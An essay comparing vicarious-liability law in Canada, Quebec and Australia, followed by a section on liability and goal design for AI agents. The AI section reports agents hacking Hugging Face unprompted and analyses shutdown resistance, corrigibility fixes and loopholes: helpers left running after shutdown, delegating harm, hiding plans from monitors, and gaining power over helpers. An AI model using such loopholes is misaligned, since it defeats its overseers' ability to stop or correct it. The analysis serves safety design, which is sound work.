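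The trial judge in *E.D.G. v. Hammer* held in 1998 that the school board was not vicariously liable for abuse by Hammer, a janitor. The board had given him an opportunity for abuse, but not the kind of authority or tasks that would significantly increase the risk of it. He could not even discipline a pupil. Binnie endorsed this ruling in *Jacobi*, so E.D.G. did not appeal on the point. She appealed on other grounds, which the Supreme Court of Canada rejected in 2003. McLachlin, who had dissented in *Jacobi*, wrote for eight of the nine justices and restated the *Jacobi* majority's rule that an employer does not create the risk merely by providing an opportunity.

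The ruling is sound if liability depends on what the board entrusted to Hammer, but less sound if it depends on whether running the school raised the risk, because the school had repeatedly sent a small child to the janitors' room. The employer chose that arrangement, although it was not part of Hammer's duties.

Between 1961 and 1989 a Catholic priest named Bennett sexually abused altar boys in Newfoundland, and thirty-six of them sued. The province's Court of Appeal read *Jacobi* as protecting non-profit employers and held that the diocese's legal corporation was not vicariously liable. In *John Doe v. Bennett et al* (2004), McLachlin corrected that reading for a unanimous Supreme Court of Canada. The diocese had given Bennett great power over vulnerable boys and the opportunity to abuse it, and she found a strong and direct connection between the diocese's conduct and the abuse. The corporation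 would have had to pay even without vicarious liability, because the court also held it liable for the negligence of its bishops, who knew or should have known of the abuse and failed to stop it.

In *Ivic v. Lakovic* (2017), a woman left a party drunk and unwell in a taxi that a friend had ordered for her, and she alleged that the driver sexually assaulted her. He had no criminal record. Justice Alexandra Hoy of Ontario's Court of Appeal applied McLachlin's five factors and found for the taxi company, as the law firm McCarthy Tétrault recounts in *Ivic. v. Lakovic* (2017). The driver's opportunity for abuse was "not negligible" but smaller than Curry's. The work involved no intimacy, and the company's rules forbade touching passengers. The passenger was vulnerable, but in Hoy's view the company had given the driver no power over her beyond the task of driving, and he had "arrogated to himself"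 any other power he had. The Supreme Court of Canada later refused to hear an appeal.

Hoy's point about power is hard to accept. Curry also decided for himself to abuse his position. The taxi company's business had put a drunk stranger alone in a car that its driver controlled, and driving drunk people home is a large part of that business. Hoy's point about prevention is stronger. Nobody had shown what precautions a taxi company could take beyond ordinary care, so she was "reluctant to conclude" that liability would deter assaults, *Law Times* reported. But McLachlin had no such evidence in *Bazley* either, and Hoy was in effect asking the passenger to prove a deterrent effect that the Supreme Court had been willing to assume for the child.

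### Power that comes with the job

De Stefano (2020), in *A Comparative Look at Vicarious Liability for Intentional Wrongs*, reviewed the Canadian decisions that followed *Bazley* and found that assault claims tended to succeed where the job let the employee isolate the victim and where the employer had created or increased a power imbalance between them. The table lists some of the cases he discusses, with Hammer's added.

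| Wrongdoer | Job let him be alone with the victim | Job gave him power over the victim | Employer liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| School janitor | Yes | No | No |
| Taxi driver | Yes | No, in Hoy's view | No |
| Parish priest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parole officer who assaulted a teenager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Police officer who assaulted a driver he had stopped | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ultrasound technician | Yes | Yes, through the patient's trust | Yes |

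The last two rows closely resemble *Mary M.* and *Lisa M.* California's highest court treated police power as unique and found the hospital not liable. Ontario's Court of Appeal, in *Weingerl v. Seo* (2005), held an ultrasound clinic liable for a technician who performed unauthorized tests on a patient, touched her and filmed her undressed. It reasoned that patients trust medical staff and that technicians regularly work alone with them in private rooms.

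Power distinguishes the successful claims in the table from the unsuccessful ones, but isolation does not. The match is less impressive than it looks, because whether there was power is itself a judgment that the judge makes while deciding the case. Hoy, for example, could have found that a driver has power over a passenger too drunk to get home by herself.

An abuser's power over the victim is not always enough to make an institution liable. In 2003 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hold a provincial government liable for foster parents who abused children in their care. Foster parents have as much power over a child as Curry, the employee in Bazley, had, but the government had little control over how they used it.

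Fraud does not require isolating the victim, and judges ask whether the employee's job made the fraud look like ordinary service. An accounting employee at Alberta's workers' compensation board persuaded friends and relatives to hand over money for investments. The board did not have to pay, because selling investments was not part of her work and the board had done little to make her look like an adviser. An investment firm did have to pay for counsellors who misled a client in surroundings that identified them with the firm.

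*Vicarious Liability: The Two Approaches* (Priel, 2023) argues that *Bazley* and *Jacobi* rest on different philosophies despite their apparent agreement. On Priel's reading, Binnie asked whether the employee committed the tort in his capacity as an employee. McLachlin treated employer liability more as a way to have victims compensated by whoever could best prevent, insure or spread the loss, so for her it mattered most that the job had given the employee the opportunity to commit the tort. A 2005 decision about a baker and odd-job man who abused a child at a residential school seemed to settle the matter in Binnie's favour. Writing for a majority that included McLachlin, Binnie stressed "job-created power" and the nature of the employee's duties.

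Priel's best evidence that the disagreement survived is *Insurance Corporation of British Columbia v. Ari*. A claims adjuster looked up customers in the public motor insurer's database and sold their details. British Columbia's Court of Appeal held the insurer vicariously liable, relying on *Bazley* without mentioning *Jacobi*. De Stefano's pattern would not have predicted this result, because the adjuster had no relationship with the customers. A risk test easily explains it, since few people outside the insurer could have looked up those records. Priel also objects that the judges praised deterrence without asking what it would involve. The obvious precaution is to monitor employees' every keystroke, which would itself intrude on privacy.

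Priel probably overstates how far McLachlin relied on compensation, since she thought compensation fair only where the employer had increased the risk. But he is right that her test and Binnie's can lead to different results when a job gives an employee a dangerous opportunity but no authority over anyone.

### Quebec and the employer's benefit

Quebec's civil code makes an employer liable for faults its subordinates commit "in the performance of their duties". For deliberate wrongs, Quebec judges have mostly read this as a form of the purpose test. In a case from the 1920s, a drunk Hudson's Bay Company supervisor shot a subordinate in the leg for suggesting he get dressed. The Supreme Court of Canada held the company liable because the supervisor had been asserting his authority, and added that the result would probably have been different if he had acted out of a personal vendetta. By 1998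 Quebec's Court of Appeal required the employee to have acted at least partly for the employer's benefit.

De Stefano thinks the results are close to arbitrary:

- A night watchman set fire to the building he was guarding so that he could put the fire out and look heroic. The judge held his employer liable, partly because a successful rescue would have improved the company's reputation.
- A social worker sent herself death threats to frame a child's parents, whom she believed to be abusive. Her employer was liable because its mission was to protect children.
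- Another watchman invited a friend to raid the trucks he was guarding. His employer was not liable, because it gained nothing.

De Stefano points out that the social worker's employer had to pay for the fake threats but would not have had to if she had assaulted the child. He argues that Quebec should adopt McLachlin's test, which focuses on the employer's conduct and gives employers a reason to remove dangerous opportunities. Under the benefit test, a lawyer could fairly advise an employer just to avoid negligence.

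A few Quebec judges had agreed with him, including one who applied *Bazley* in 2014 to priests at a boarding school, but most had not. The case of the guard who committed arson is difficult for both the *Bazley* test and the benefit test. The judge applied *Bazley* first, reasoning that the guard's long hours alone in the building had materially increased the risk of arson, and added that the benefit test would lead to the same result. McLachlin, though, had thought it clear that an employer would not be liable for a guard who set a fire for his own amusement.

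### Why the Australian High Court declined the theory

In 1962 Dean Bain, a housemaster at a boarding school in Adelaide, sexually abused a twelve-year-old boarder. Bain often told the boys stories in their dormitory after lights out, and the abuse began there. The boarder decided against suing in 1997, accepted some payments from the school, and sued in 2008. South Australia's appeal court held the school vicariously liable, partly because of enterprise risk. The law firm McCabe Curwood reports that the court thought the school had materially increased the risk of abuse by trusting Bain instead of supervising him.

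The High Court of Australia's *Prince Alfred College Incorporated v ADC* (2016) reversed that decision because the claim came too late for a fair trial. The headmaster, the senior master and the chaplain of 1962 were dead. The judges therefore did not decide whether the school was vicariously liable, but five of the seven wrote a joint opinion to guide lower courts on the question.

The Australian judges gave several reasons for not following Canada. They regarded the idea that an employer should pay for risks its business creates or enhances as a policy choice, and said it had "found no real support in Australia or the United Kingdom". People may reasonably differ about policy and the allocation of risk, so they thought a rule based on these would depend on the judge. They were also wary of anything that might push vicarious liability towards absolute liability and place a heavy burden on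 employers who had done nothing wrong. Since nobody had found a satisfactory general principle, they preferred to compare each new case with decided ones and see which features of the job had mattered.

They modelled their approach mainly on two English cases. In the first, from 1912, a solicitor's clerk tricked a client into signing her properties over to him. In the second, from 1966, a cleaner's employee stole the mink he was meant to clean. In both, the employer had put the employee in a position towards the victim that gave him the occasion to commit the wrong. They contrasted these with *Deatons v. Flew* (1949), in which a barmaid threw a glass at a customer who had asked to see the licensee, blinding him in one eye. The judge in that case called it an act of personal resentment unconnected with her work. Traynor, who had held a builder liable for a hammer thrown by an employee, might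 well have disagreed.

The judges drew what they called the relevant approach from these cases. As the law firm Colin Biggers & Paisley (2016) summarized it, a court considers any special role the employer gave the employee and the position this gave him in relation to the victim. The features that count include authority, power, trust, control and the ability to achieve intimacy. If the employee took advantage of that position, the employer may be liable. McCabe Curwood thought the school would probably have lost under this approach if the claim had been brought in time.

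Most of these features are also in McLachlin's list, and the Australian judges acknowledged that Canadian courts in practice considered similar things. They dropped only the question of whether the business had raised the risk. That omission makes little difference for a housemaster, but it would matter a great deal for Lane, who had no special role towards the shipyard and no authority over anyone in it.

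### A drunken return to shared housing

In 2023 the High Court of Australia decided a case very like Lane's, *CCIG Investments Pty Ltd v Schokman*. Mr Schokman worked at a resort on an island off Queensland, and his contract required him to live there in shared staff housing. At about 3:30 one morning his roommate and colleague, Mr Hewett, came back drunk and urinated on him while he slept. The shock aggravated an existing sleep disorder. Queensland's Court of Appeal held the resort's owner liable, but the High Court unanimously reversed the decision.

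| | *Bushey* | *Schokman* |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoer | Drunken sailor, off duty, soon after midnight | Drunken resort worker, off duty, about 3:30 a.m. |
| Why he was there | He lived aboard the ship under repair | He lived in staff housing, as his job required |
| Why the victim could not keep him out | The repair contract gave the crew access | The employment contract required a shared room |
| The act | Deliberate, for no known reason | Accidental |
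| Aim of serving the employer | None | None |
| Victim | An outside business | A fellow employee |
| Employer liable | Yes | No |

Cooper Grace Ward, the employer's law firm, wrote in *A significant outcome for employers in High Court case examining vicarious liability* (2023) that the judgment limits liability to acts that the employer authorized or required, or that were incidental to the job. The judges looked for a link between the act and the work Hewett was employed to do. According to the case digest Benchmark (2023), they reasoned that his contract linked him to the room only as an occupier is linked to a landlord, and a landlord is not vicariously liable for its occupiers. On this approach, an Australian judge would have found for the government in *Bushey* because Lane was not employed to turn valves.

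On Friendly's reasoning, a resort that houses its staff two to a room on an island should expect that some of them will drink and that sooner or later one will do something disgusting or dangerous to a roommate. It would not matter that nobody could foresee this particular accident. Hewett's victim also had to be a roommate, since nobody else would have been in that room at half past three.

The owner's best reply is that drunken roommates are common on the mainland too, so a young hospitality worker might have had one anyway. By contrast, someone who does not live on a ship in dry dock rarely has an opportunity to sink one. On Sykes's measure, the Coast Guard therefore increased the risk proportionately more than the resort did. But a tenant on the mainland can choose his roommate or move out, and Schokman could do neither without losing his job. Friendly's test favours him, though less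 clearly than the similarity between the two cases suggests.

A Canadian court might well have agreed with the Australian one. In 2011 a British Columbia judge refused to hold an employer liable when one plumber assaulted another, because their work involved no physical intimacy. Hewett and Schokman shared a bedroom, which is more intimate than working together as plumbers, but this gave Hewett no power over Schokman.

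### Priests, tutors and the present law

The two countries differ more sharply on which relationships can give rise to vicarious liability. In *Bird v. DP* (2024), the High Court of Australia considered an assistant parish priest who had sexually abused a five-year-old boy in 1971 during visits to the family's home. The lower courts had held the diocese vicariously liable although the priest was not its employee. The High Court reversed them, and the majority confined vicarious liability to employment, declining to follow English courts, which had extended it to relationships like employment.

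Bennett was also a parish priest, and in Canada his diocese had to pay. In 2020, in *John Doe (G.E.B. #25)*, Newfoundland's Court of Appeal went further and held a church body liable for abuse by men who ran an orphanage, even though the church body did not employ them. According to a blog post on the case, the judges considered the whole relationship and gave most weight to whether the church body had been in a position to manage the risk.

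The Australian rule that limits vicarious liability to employment is arbitrary from the standpoint of enterprise risk, because a bishop who sends a priest into family homes creates the same danger whether or not the priest has an employment contract. But the limit gives a defendant an answer early in a case and leaves extensions to legislatures. New South Wales had already passed such an extension in 2018, covering child abuse by people in roles similar to employment if the abuse occurred after the law took effect.

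In Australia, an employer is vicariously liable for a deliberate wrong if the role it gave the employee supplied the occasion for it; mere opportunity is not enough. In Canada, *Bazley* is still the test and *Jacobi* still limits it. British Columbia's Court of Appeal relied on that limit in *H.N. v. School District No. 61*, as Sutton (2025) explains in *"Mere Opportunity" Is Not Sufficient To Ground A Finding Of Vicarious Liability*. Mondaq's *School Board Not Liable for Tutor's Sexual Abuse* describes what appears to be the same dispute. A teacher arranged for a retired colleague to tutor a pupil, and the sessions moved from the school to the tutor's home, where he abused the pupil over about five years.

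### Whether the rival tests are more predictable

The most common complaint about enterprise risk is that nobody can predict how a judge will apply it. *Jacobi* is the standard example, and Binnie later warned that frequent appeals to general principles invite subjective judgments and more litigation. Australian judges quoted his warning with approval.

The High Court judges in Bain's case offered little that was clearer than McLachlin's test. They kept the phrase "course of employment" but conceded that it is partly a conclusion and gives little guidance in new cases. The trial judge in that case, using the traditional formulas, thought Bain's abuse had nothing to do with his proper role, while three appeal judges held the school liable, each for different reasons. Queensland's Court of Appeal and the High Court still disagreed about Schokman under the newer approach. In England, judges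 asked whether a wrong was so closely connected with the job that liability would be fair and just, which leaves at least as much to the judge as McLachlin's test does. Quebec's benefit test is less certain than it sounds, since the arsonist's employer could hardly have guessed that his wish to look heroic would count as a benefit to it.

Under the purpose test, a victim of sexual assault will nearly always lose, because hardly any employee commits such an assault to help his employer. A predictable rule can still be a bad one, and the test is not predictable for quarrels in which the employee's motives were mixed.

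All of this evidence comes from disputed cases, mostly appeals, where the answer was already doubtful. Neither side has compared how often lawyers wrongly predict the outcome, or how often higher courts reverse lower ones, under each test. The complaint that *Bazley* is unpredictable is therefore fair, but its test has not been shown to be less predictable than the alternative.

Canadian law seems to have become easier to predict since 1999, at least for assaults, because judges now look for power conferred by the job. A lawyer can usually find that power in a job description, whereas almost nobody has figures on how much a job raises the risk of assault. But conferring power is not the same as raising risk. A lawyer can now tell a taxi company with some confidence that it will not have to pay for a driver's assault on a passenger, and it is far from clear that her advice would change if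 a survey found that drunk passengers were ten times safer on a bus than in a taxi.

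## AI agents as helpers: the questions for law and for goal design, 2015–2026

The employers in the cases so far all gave work to people. Firms now also give work to AI agents, programs that pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out their own steps, and these agents may pass parts of the work to other agents. In July 2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face.

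Lawyers ask when a person or firm should pay for what its AI agent does. Designers have to decide which harms done by an AI's helpers should lower the AI's own score. A helper is any person, program or AI agent to which the AI hands part of its work. The part of the AI's goal that specifies which of these harms count is its counting rule.

A good answer for lawyers may be a bad one for designers. Liability compensates the victim after the harm and influences the people who run a company, while a counting rule can only change which plans the AI ranks highest before it acts. A company that dislikes a liability rule can insure or do less business, whereas a capable AI searches for the plan that scores best under its rule as written, which may be one its designers never thought of.

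### Why purpose is a poor test for software

Suppose the parcel company replaces its dispatcher with an AI agent and tells it to get a late consignment out of a warehouse. The agent breaks into the warehouse's booking system and moves the consignment to the front of the queue. Under the purpose test, the company is liable if the agent acted at least partly to serve it.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin think that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way people do. They warn that rules that depend on intention might therefore make the use of AI immune from liability. Under such a rule, the company would owe nothing if the dispatcher had no purpose, because the dispatcher could not have meant to serve the company.

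Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, reaches the opposite result. She argues that people make AI systems solely to serve their users, and that these systems are too loyal to go off on a frolic of their own. None of their acts can then fall outside the scope of employment, so the company is liable for all of them. The test therefore cannot distinguish one harm from another, because it covers either all of them or none, depending on one's view of machine minds.

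A court could instead infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) draw on experiments in which AI agents kept to goals and formed strategies, and propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional. This would make the purpose test usable, but it would excuse the company in some of the worst cases. The company would be liable for the dispatcher that breaks into the booking system, because the dispatcher is serving the company, even if misguidedly. It would not be liable for an agent that picked up an aim of its own in training and uses the company's computers to copy itself elsewhere, because that agent is serving only itself. The ultrasound technician's hospital escaped liability on similar reasoning, but a hospital does not shape its technicians' aims the way a company that trains an agent shapes the agent's.

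### Employer liability by analogy

Lior has a better argument for making the user pay, which is that an AI agent is judgment-proof by nature. It owns nothing, so a victim can recover only from the people behind it. Those people can also train it, monitor it, insure against its mistakes and use it less. She thinks the rival analogies, which treat AI as a product, an animal or a child, all lead to a human answering for the harm.

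She identifies that human by asking who had more control and was better able to monitor the system. Her example is a 300-pound security robot that ran over a toddler in a California shopping centre. She would probably hold the mall responsible, assuming it sent the robot on patrol and could watch what it did. A designer that knew of the fault and failed to update the software would share the liability.

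Control also limits the company's liability, partly as scope of employment does for human workers. If a thief copies the dispatcher and runs it on his own computers, the parcel company doesn't control the copy, and on Lior's approach the thief is liable for what it does. But Lior dropped the scope limit because, she wrote, AI agents lacked any truly autonomous aspect, and that reason is less convincing now. She accepted that the analogy might fail once they became more than servants.

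Vicarious liability also requires a tort by the agent, and in law a program cannot commit one. Lior concludes that the user would instead be directly liable, and notes that an insurance policy may cover one kind of liability and exclude the other. In place of the missing tort, Ayres and Balkin would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or judge its conduct against an objective standard such as reasonable care, and hold the people who use it responsible. They add that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI.

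This principle is quite demanding when applied to the parcel company. When the human driver glanced at her phone and hit a pedestrian, the company had to pay even though it had been careful. If a self-driving van fails to notice the pedestrian and the court asks only whether the company chose and maintained the van sensibly, the pedestrian may get nothing, and the company has gained by replacing its driver. If the court instead asks whether the van drove as well as a reasonable driver, the company pays much as it did before.

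Ayres and Balkin do not always compare AI with a human worker. When a language model makes up a crime and attributes it to someone, they would ask whether its designers were negligent in building and training it, rather than whether a careful journalist would have published the claim. That test is sensible for a model that does no research before it answers, but less convincing for an agent that can look things up.

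Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, consider longer chains of delegation, in which a person gives a task to an orchestrator agent that divides it among other agents. A person who chooses an agent carelessly may be liable for negligent selection. Once that agent starts choosing others, Gabison and Xian think a claim for negligent supervision is more likely. Each layer makes supervision harder, because the person sees only what the orchestrator reports. They also argue that holding only the orchestrator liable gives nobody an incentive to improve the agents beneath it.

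If a court cannot tell which agent in a multi-agent system caused the harm, it may hold each of the parties behind the agents liable for the whole loss, infer carelessness from the accident itself, or treat the use of such systems as a risky activity subject to strict liability. Gabison and Xian considered systems of up to tens of agents and doubted that larger ones would soon be practical. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, according to *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026).

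### The law in December 2026

California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm".

The bill was mostly a precaution, because the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had used this defence successfully. The best-known attempt was in Canada. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02.

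Under AB 316, the victim must still prove every element of the claim, so a company sued for negligence can win by showing that it took care. Two business groups objected that the bill might keep out evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, and the enacted section expressly allows such evidence. A company may therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did, which comes close to arguing that the agent acted on its own. Courts will have to separate the two arguments, and could do so with Friendly's distinction in *Bushey* between the particular accident and the long run.

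Nguyen and colleagues worry about a less formal version of the same defence. They argue that calling agents "rogue" or "misaligned" shifts attention from a company's decisions to its software's behaviour, and so helps the company build its defence. They would start with the managers' decisions. They write that OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs weeks before the intrusion and had restarted the evaluation after an earlier compromise. If so, a court might not need a theory of liability without fault. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI is facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and that its rival Anthropic has called liability for autonomous AI an open legal question.

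In Australia, a company may face greater liability for its AI agents than for its employees. The law firm Mallesons notes in *Agentic AI* that an employer is generally not liable for a worker who goes off on a frolic of their own. An AI agent, however, is an IT system, not an employee or a legal agent, and Mallesons advises companies to assume that they will be liable for what it does.

The European Union has taken a different route, through the law on defective products. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) into national law, though Austria did not yet have a government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and it defines software as a product. A manufacturer, including a firm that sells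 someone else's system under its own brand, must pay for harm caused by a defect even if it was not at fault. Several provisions matter particularly for AI agents:

- A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale, and of other products likely to be used with it.
- A manufacturer that still controls its software cannot escape by showing that a defect in it arose after the sale. This includes a failure to supply updates needed for safety.
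- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the victim shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume it unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.
- The manufacturer escapes if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of non-professional data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that it does not cover a user whose agent wastes their money. It also does not cover another company that the agent breaks into. A more basic difference from enterprise liability is that victims have no claim under the directive when an agent is as safe as anyone is entitled to expect, even if the harm is characteristic of running AI agents.

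The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that Europe already had enough regulation. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a similar push by US senators of both parties, who want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI.

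Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would apply to advanced AI an existing rule of American tort law, under which those who carry on extremely dangerous activities pay for the harm even when they are not at fault. He argues that no precaution can remove all of the risk that advanced AI poses to digital infrastructure, which resembles Harper and James's argument from the inevitable toll of an enterprise. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, lists as drawbacks that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source development, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses.

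### Why designers limit what an AI will do

Liability gives a company a reason to build agents that do less harm, but its engineers must still decide what goal to give them. This is difficult partly because almost any goal can make the same dangerous steps useful, such as keeping power or avoiding shutdown, which are known as convergent instrumental subgoals. Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008 in *The Basic AI Drives*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it. A dispatching AI that scores one point for each parcel it sends out could resist being switched off at noon even without a will to live, because it would score nothing for parcels it had not yet sent.

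One way designers have tried to weaken such subgoals is to set a bounded task, such as delivering 300 particular parcels by six o'clock instead of as many as possible. This removes the reward for expanding the business. But an extra van or a backup computer may raise the chance of delivering all 300 from 99 to 99.9 per cent, so the AI may still have some reason to gather resources.

Another approach is to penalize side effects. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a version called attainable utility preservation, in which the AI loses points when an action changes how well it could pursue a range of other goals. A password to a city's traffic lights would help with many goals, so the AI would lose points for acquiring it, even if it never used it.

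A more specific proposal makes the AI indifferent to shutdown. In *Corrigibility*, published in 2015, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong called an AI corrigible if it cooperates with its designers' attempts to correct it or switch it off. They examined a method based on earlier work by Armstrong. Let N(a) be the average score the AI expects after action a if nobody presses the shutdown button, S(a) the average score if somebody does, and p the chance of a press. An ordinary AI compares actions by (1 − p)N(a) + pS(a). The designers add a correction of N(a) − S(a) whenever somebody presses the button, which gives:

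(1 − p)N(a) + p[S(a) + N(a) − S(a)] = N(a)

The chance that someone presses the button no longer affects the AI's choice. Suppose an AI dispatcher expects 300 points for a full day and none if someone shuts it down in the morning, the chance of a shutdown is one in ten, and it loses 5 points by disabling the button. Without the correction, leaving the button alone is worth 270 points and disabling it 295, so the AI disables it. With the correction, leaving it alone is worth 300 points and disabling it is still worth 295, so the AI leaves it alone.

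### The helper leak

The corrected AI's score depends only on what happens if nobody presses the shutdown button. Suppose the dispatcher is about to build a helper program to run the afternoon round. It expects 299 points if it connects the helper to the button and 300 if it doesn't, so it leaves the helper unconnected. When the designers press the button, the dispatcher stops without resisting, but the helper continues the work they wanted to stop.

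Soares and his co-authors foresaw this difficulty when they required that a corrigible system preserve its designers' ability to correct it, even as it creates new systems. They concluded that no proposal had been shown to meet all their requirements.

In a series of posts in 2020, Armstrong described a similar loophole in penalties for side effects. If the penalty is on changes in the AI's own abilities, it applies when the AI builds a powerful helper that follows its orders, because commanding the helper makes the AI more powerful. The AI can avoid the penalty by building a helper that pursues the same task but ignores its orders and even holds the AI back, so that the AI's own abilities stay the same. The measured side effect is then close to zero, even though a powerful system that nobody controls is pursuing the task.

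The delivery company did much the same when it gave a route to a penniless contractor and avoided telling him how to drive. A rule that makes people liable only for what they control gives them a reason to control less.

Newer proposals for shutdownable agents face the same problem. Elliott Thornley suggested training an agent to have no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time, while still preferring better results among runs of equal length. In 2024 he and several colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds to behave roughly this way. Such an agent would have little reason to give up anything to run longer. However, a helper that outlasts the agent does not lengthen the agent's own run. If the goal counts parcels delivered after the agent has stopped, the run that leaves such a helper behind scores better than one of equal length that does not.

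Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks deference to humans and access to the off switch above the agent's task, and extends its guarantees to agents that create other agents as helpers.

Requiring an AI to build its own limits into every program it creates would solve part of the problem, but it would not cover a human driver, who has no shutdown button, or an agent that belongs to another company. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents to obey human laws. Designers of such agents must also decide when an agent that breaks no law itself is responsible for engaging one that does.

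### Four counting rules

Suppose the dispatcher earns one point for each of 300 parcels and loses 1,000 points for each break-in or injury that its rule counts against it. The table applies four such rules to harms done by its helpers. A fifth rule, which counts only harms that arise from risks characteristic of the delegated task, needs to be discussed separately.

| What the helper does | Own acts only | Intended outcomes | Everything that would not have happened otherwise | Everything foreseeable |
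|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks into the warehouse's system on the AI's orders | Not counted | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Breaks in after the AI tells it to do "whatever it takes" | Not counted | Not counted | Counted | Counted |
| Carelessly hits a pedestrian on the delivery round | Not counted | Not counted | Counted | Counted |
| Buys a motorbike with the wages and injures someone a year later | Not counted | Not counted | Counted | Depends on how broadly one describes the harm |
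| Punches a cousin at a wedding, as he had told friends he would in messages the AI has read | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | Counted |

If the designers penalize only the AI's own acts, the dispatcher loses 1,000 points for breaking into the warehouse itself but none if a helper does it. Its total is −700 if it breaks in and 300 if it delegates. The rule therefore shifts the harmful act to a helper without preventing it, and rewards delegation most for the acts the designers wanted to stop.

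A rule that counts only the outcomes an AI intends would cover a direct order to a helper, but not an AI that says "whatever it takes" to a helper known for breaking into things. The AI would not even need the secret order that Justice Willes had in mind in the omnibus case, because it could choose a helper that was likely to ignore its official instructions. Training may make this worse. If designers deduct points whenever they find a harmful plan in the AI's reasoning, it will favour systems that get the same result without writing the plan down. One advantage of the rule is that the AI gains nothing by policing what its helpers do on their own account.

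Counting everything that would not have happened otherwise closes both gaps, but it makes the AI answerable for such effects for the rest of its helpers' lives. Suppose the dispatcher uses a hundred drivers for one day. On each later day, each driver has a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone in a way that would not have happened without that day's work, perhaps because of the motorbike. The expected penalty is a tenth of a point a day, or 365 points over ten years, more than the AI earned by delivering the parcels.

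Suppose the AI can halve the risk by watching the drivers, and that watching them loses it a hundredth of a point a day. Over ten years, watching saves it a net 146 points. The AI can do this only if it is still running, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off at six o'clock. It also has a reason to read the drivers' messages or disable their motorbikes if doing so would reduce the risk further for a small loss of points. The same reasoning applies indefinitely, and to anyone the drivers hire. The rule, which the designers adopted to stop the AI from gaining power through its helpers, therefore gives it a reason to seek power over them.

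The AI might refuse to use helpers, which is safer but makes it much less useful. Designers could also stop counting harms after a month, but the AI would then ignore slow harms and might prefer helpers whose damage appears late. Or they could penalize interference with the drivers, but the outcome would then depend on how the two penalties compare and on which kinds of supervision the designers classed as interference. An employer liable for every harm its workers would not otherwise have done would have similar incentives, but the law forbids it to lock them up, and it can hire fewer people. An AI is limited only by its abilities and by whatever constraints its designers managed to write into it.

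Counting individual events also creates a problem. Sending out a van delays other cars by a few seconds and so changes which collisions happen across the city. It prevents some collisions and causes others. A rule that counts only the new ones holds the dispatcher responsible for many accidents, even if its vans left the total unchanged.

A rule that counts every foreseeable harm moves towards unlimited counting as the AI gets better at prediction. Foreseeability limits liability in court because a judge asks what an ordinary person or business should have expected, but a capable AI can foresee far more. Designers could instead count only harms above some probability, say one in a hundred. The AI could then replace one helper that has a 5 per cent chance of doing harm with ten that each have a half per cent chance. The total risk would still be about 4.9 per cent, and the rule would count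 none of it.

A rule based on what the AI actually foresaw gives it a reason not to look for risks, or to choose helpers it cannot predict. Ayres and Balkin's objective standard would remove that incentive, because it depends on what is reasonably foreseeable. But designers would have to decide what is reasonably foreseeable to a system that notices things no person would, and the AI would have to apply that standard while planning, with no court to correct it.

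A foreseeability rule also covers harms that the AI did nothing to cause. The driver in the last row of the table would have punched his cousin even if he had never delivered a parcel, but the rule gives an AI dispatcher that has read his messages a reason to keep him away from the wedding.

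## Counting the risks characteristic of a delegated task in an AI's goal

Enterprise risk theory suggests counting harm caused by a helper against an AI if delegating the task, with the powers the helper was given, significantly raised the chance of that kind of harm. This rule falls between counting none of the harms helpers cause, which would let the AI pass harmful work to them, and counting every consequence of using them, which would give it a reason to watch over them indefinitely.

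If a careless driver hits a pedestrian while delivering parcels for the dispatcher AI, the injury counts, because sending a van out all day makes such a collision much more likely. A break-in counts if the AI told a helper with a history of break-ins to do whatever it takes. The driver's punch at the wedding does not count, because he would have thrown it anyway, so the AI gains nothing by reading his messages.

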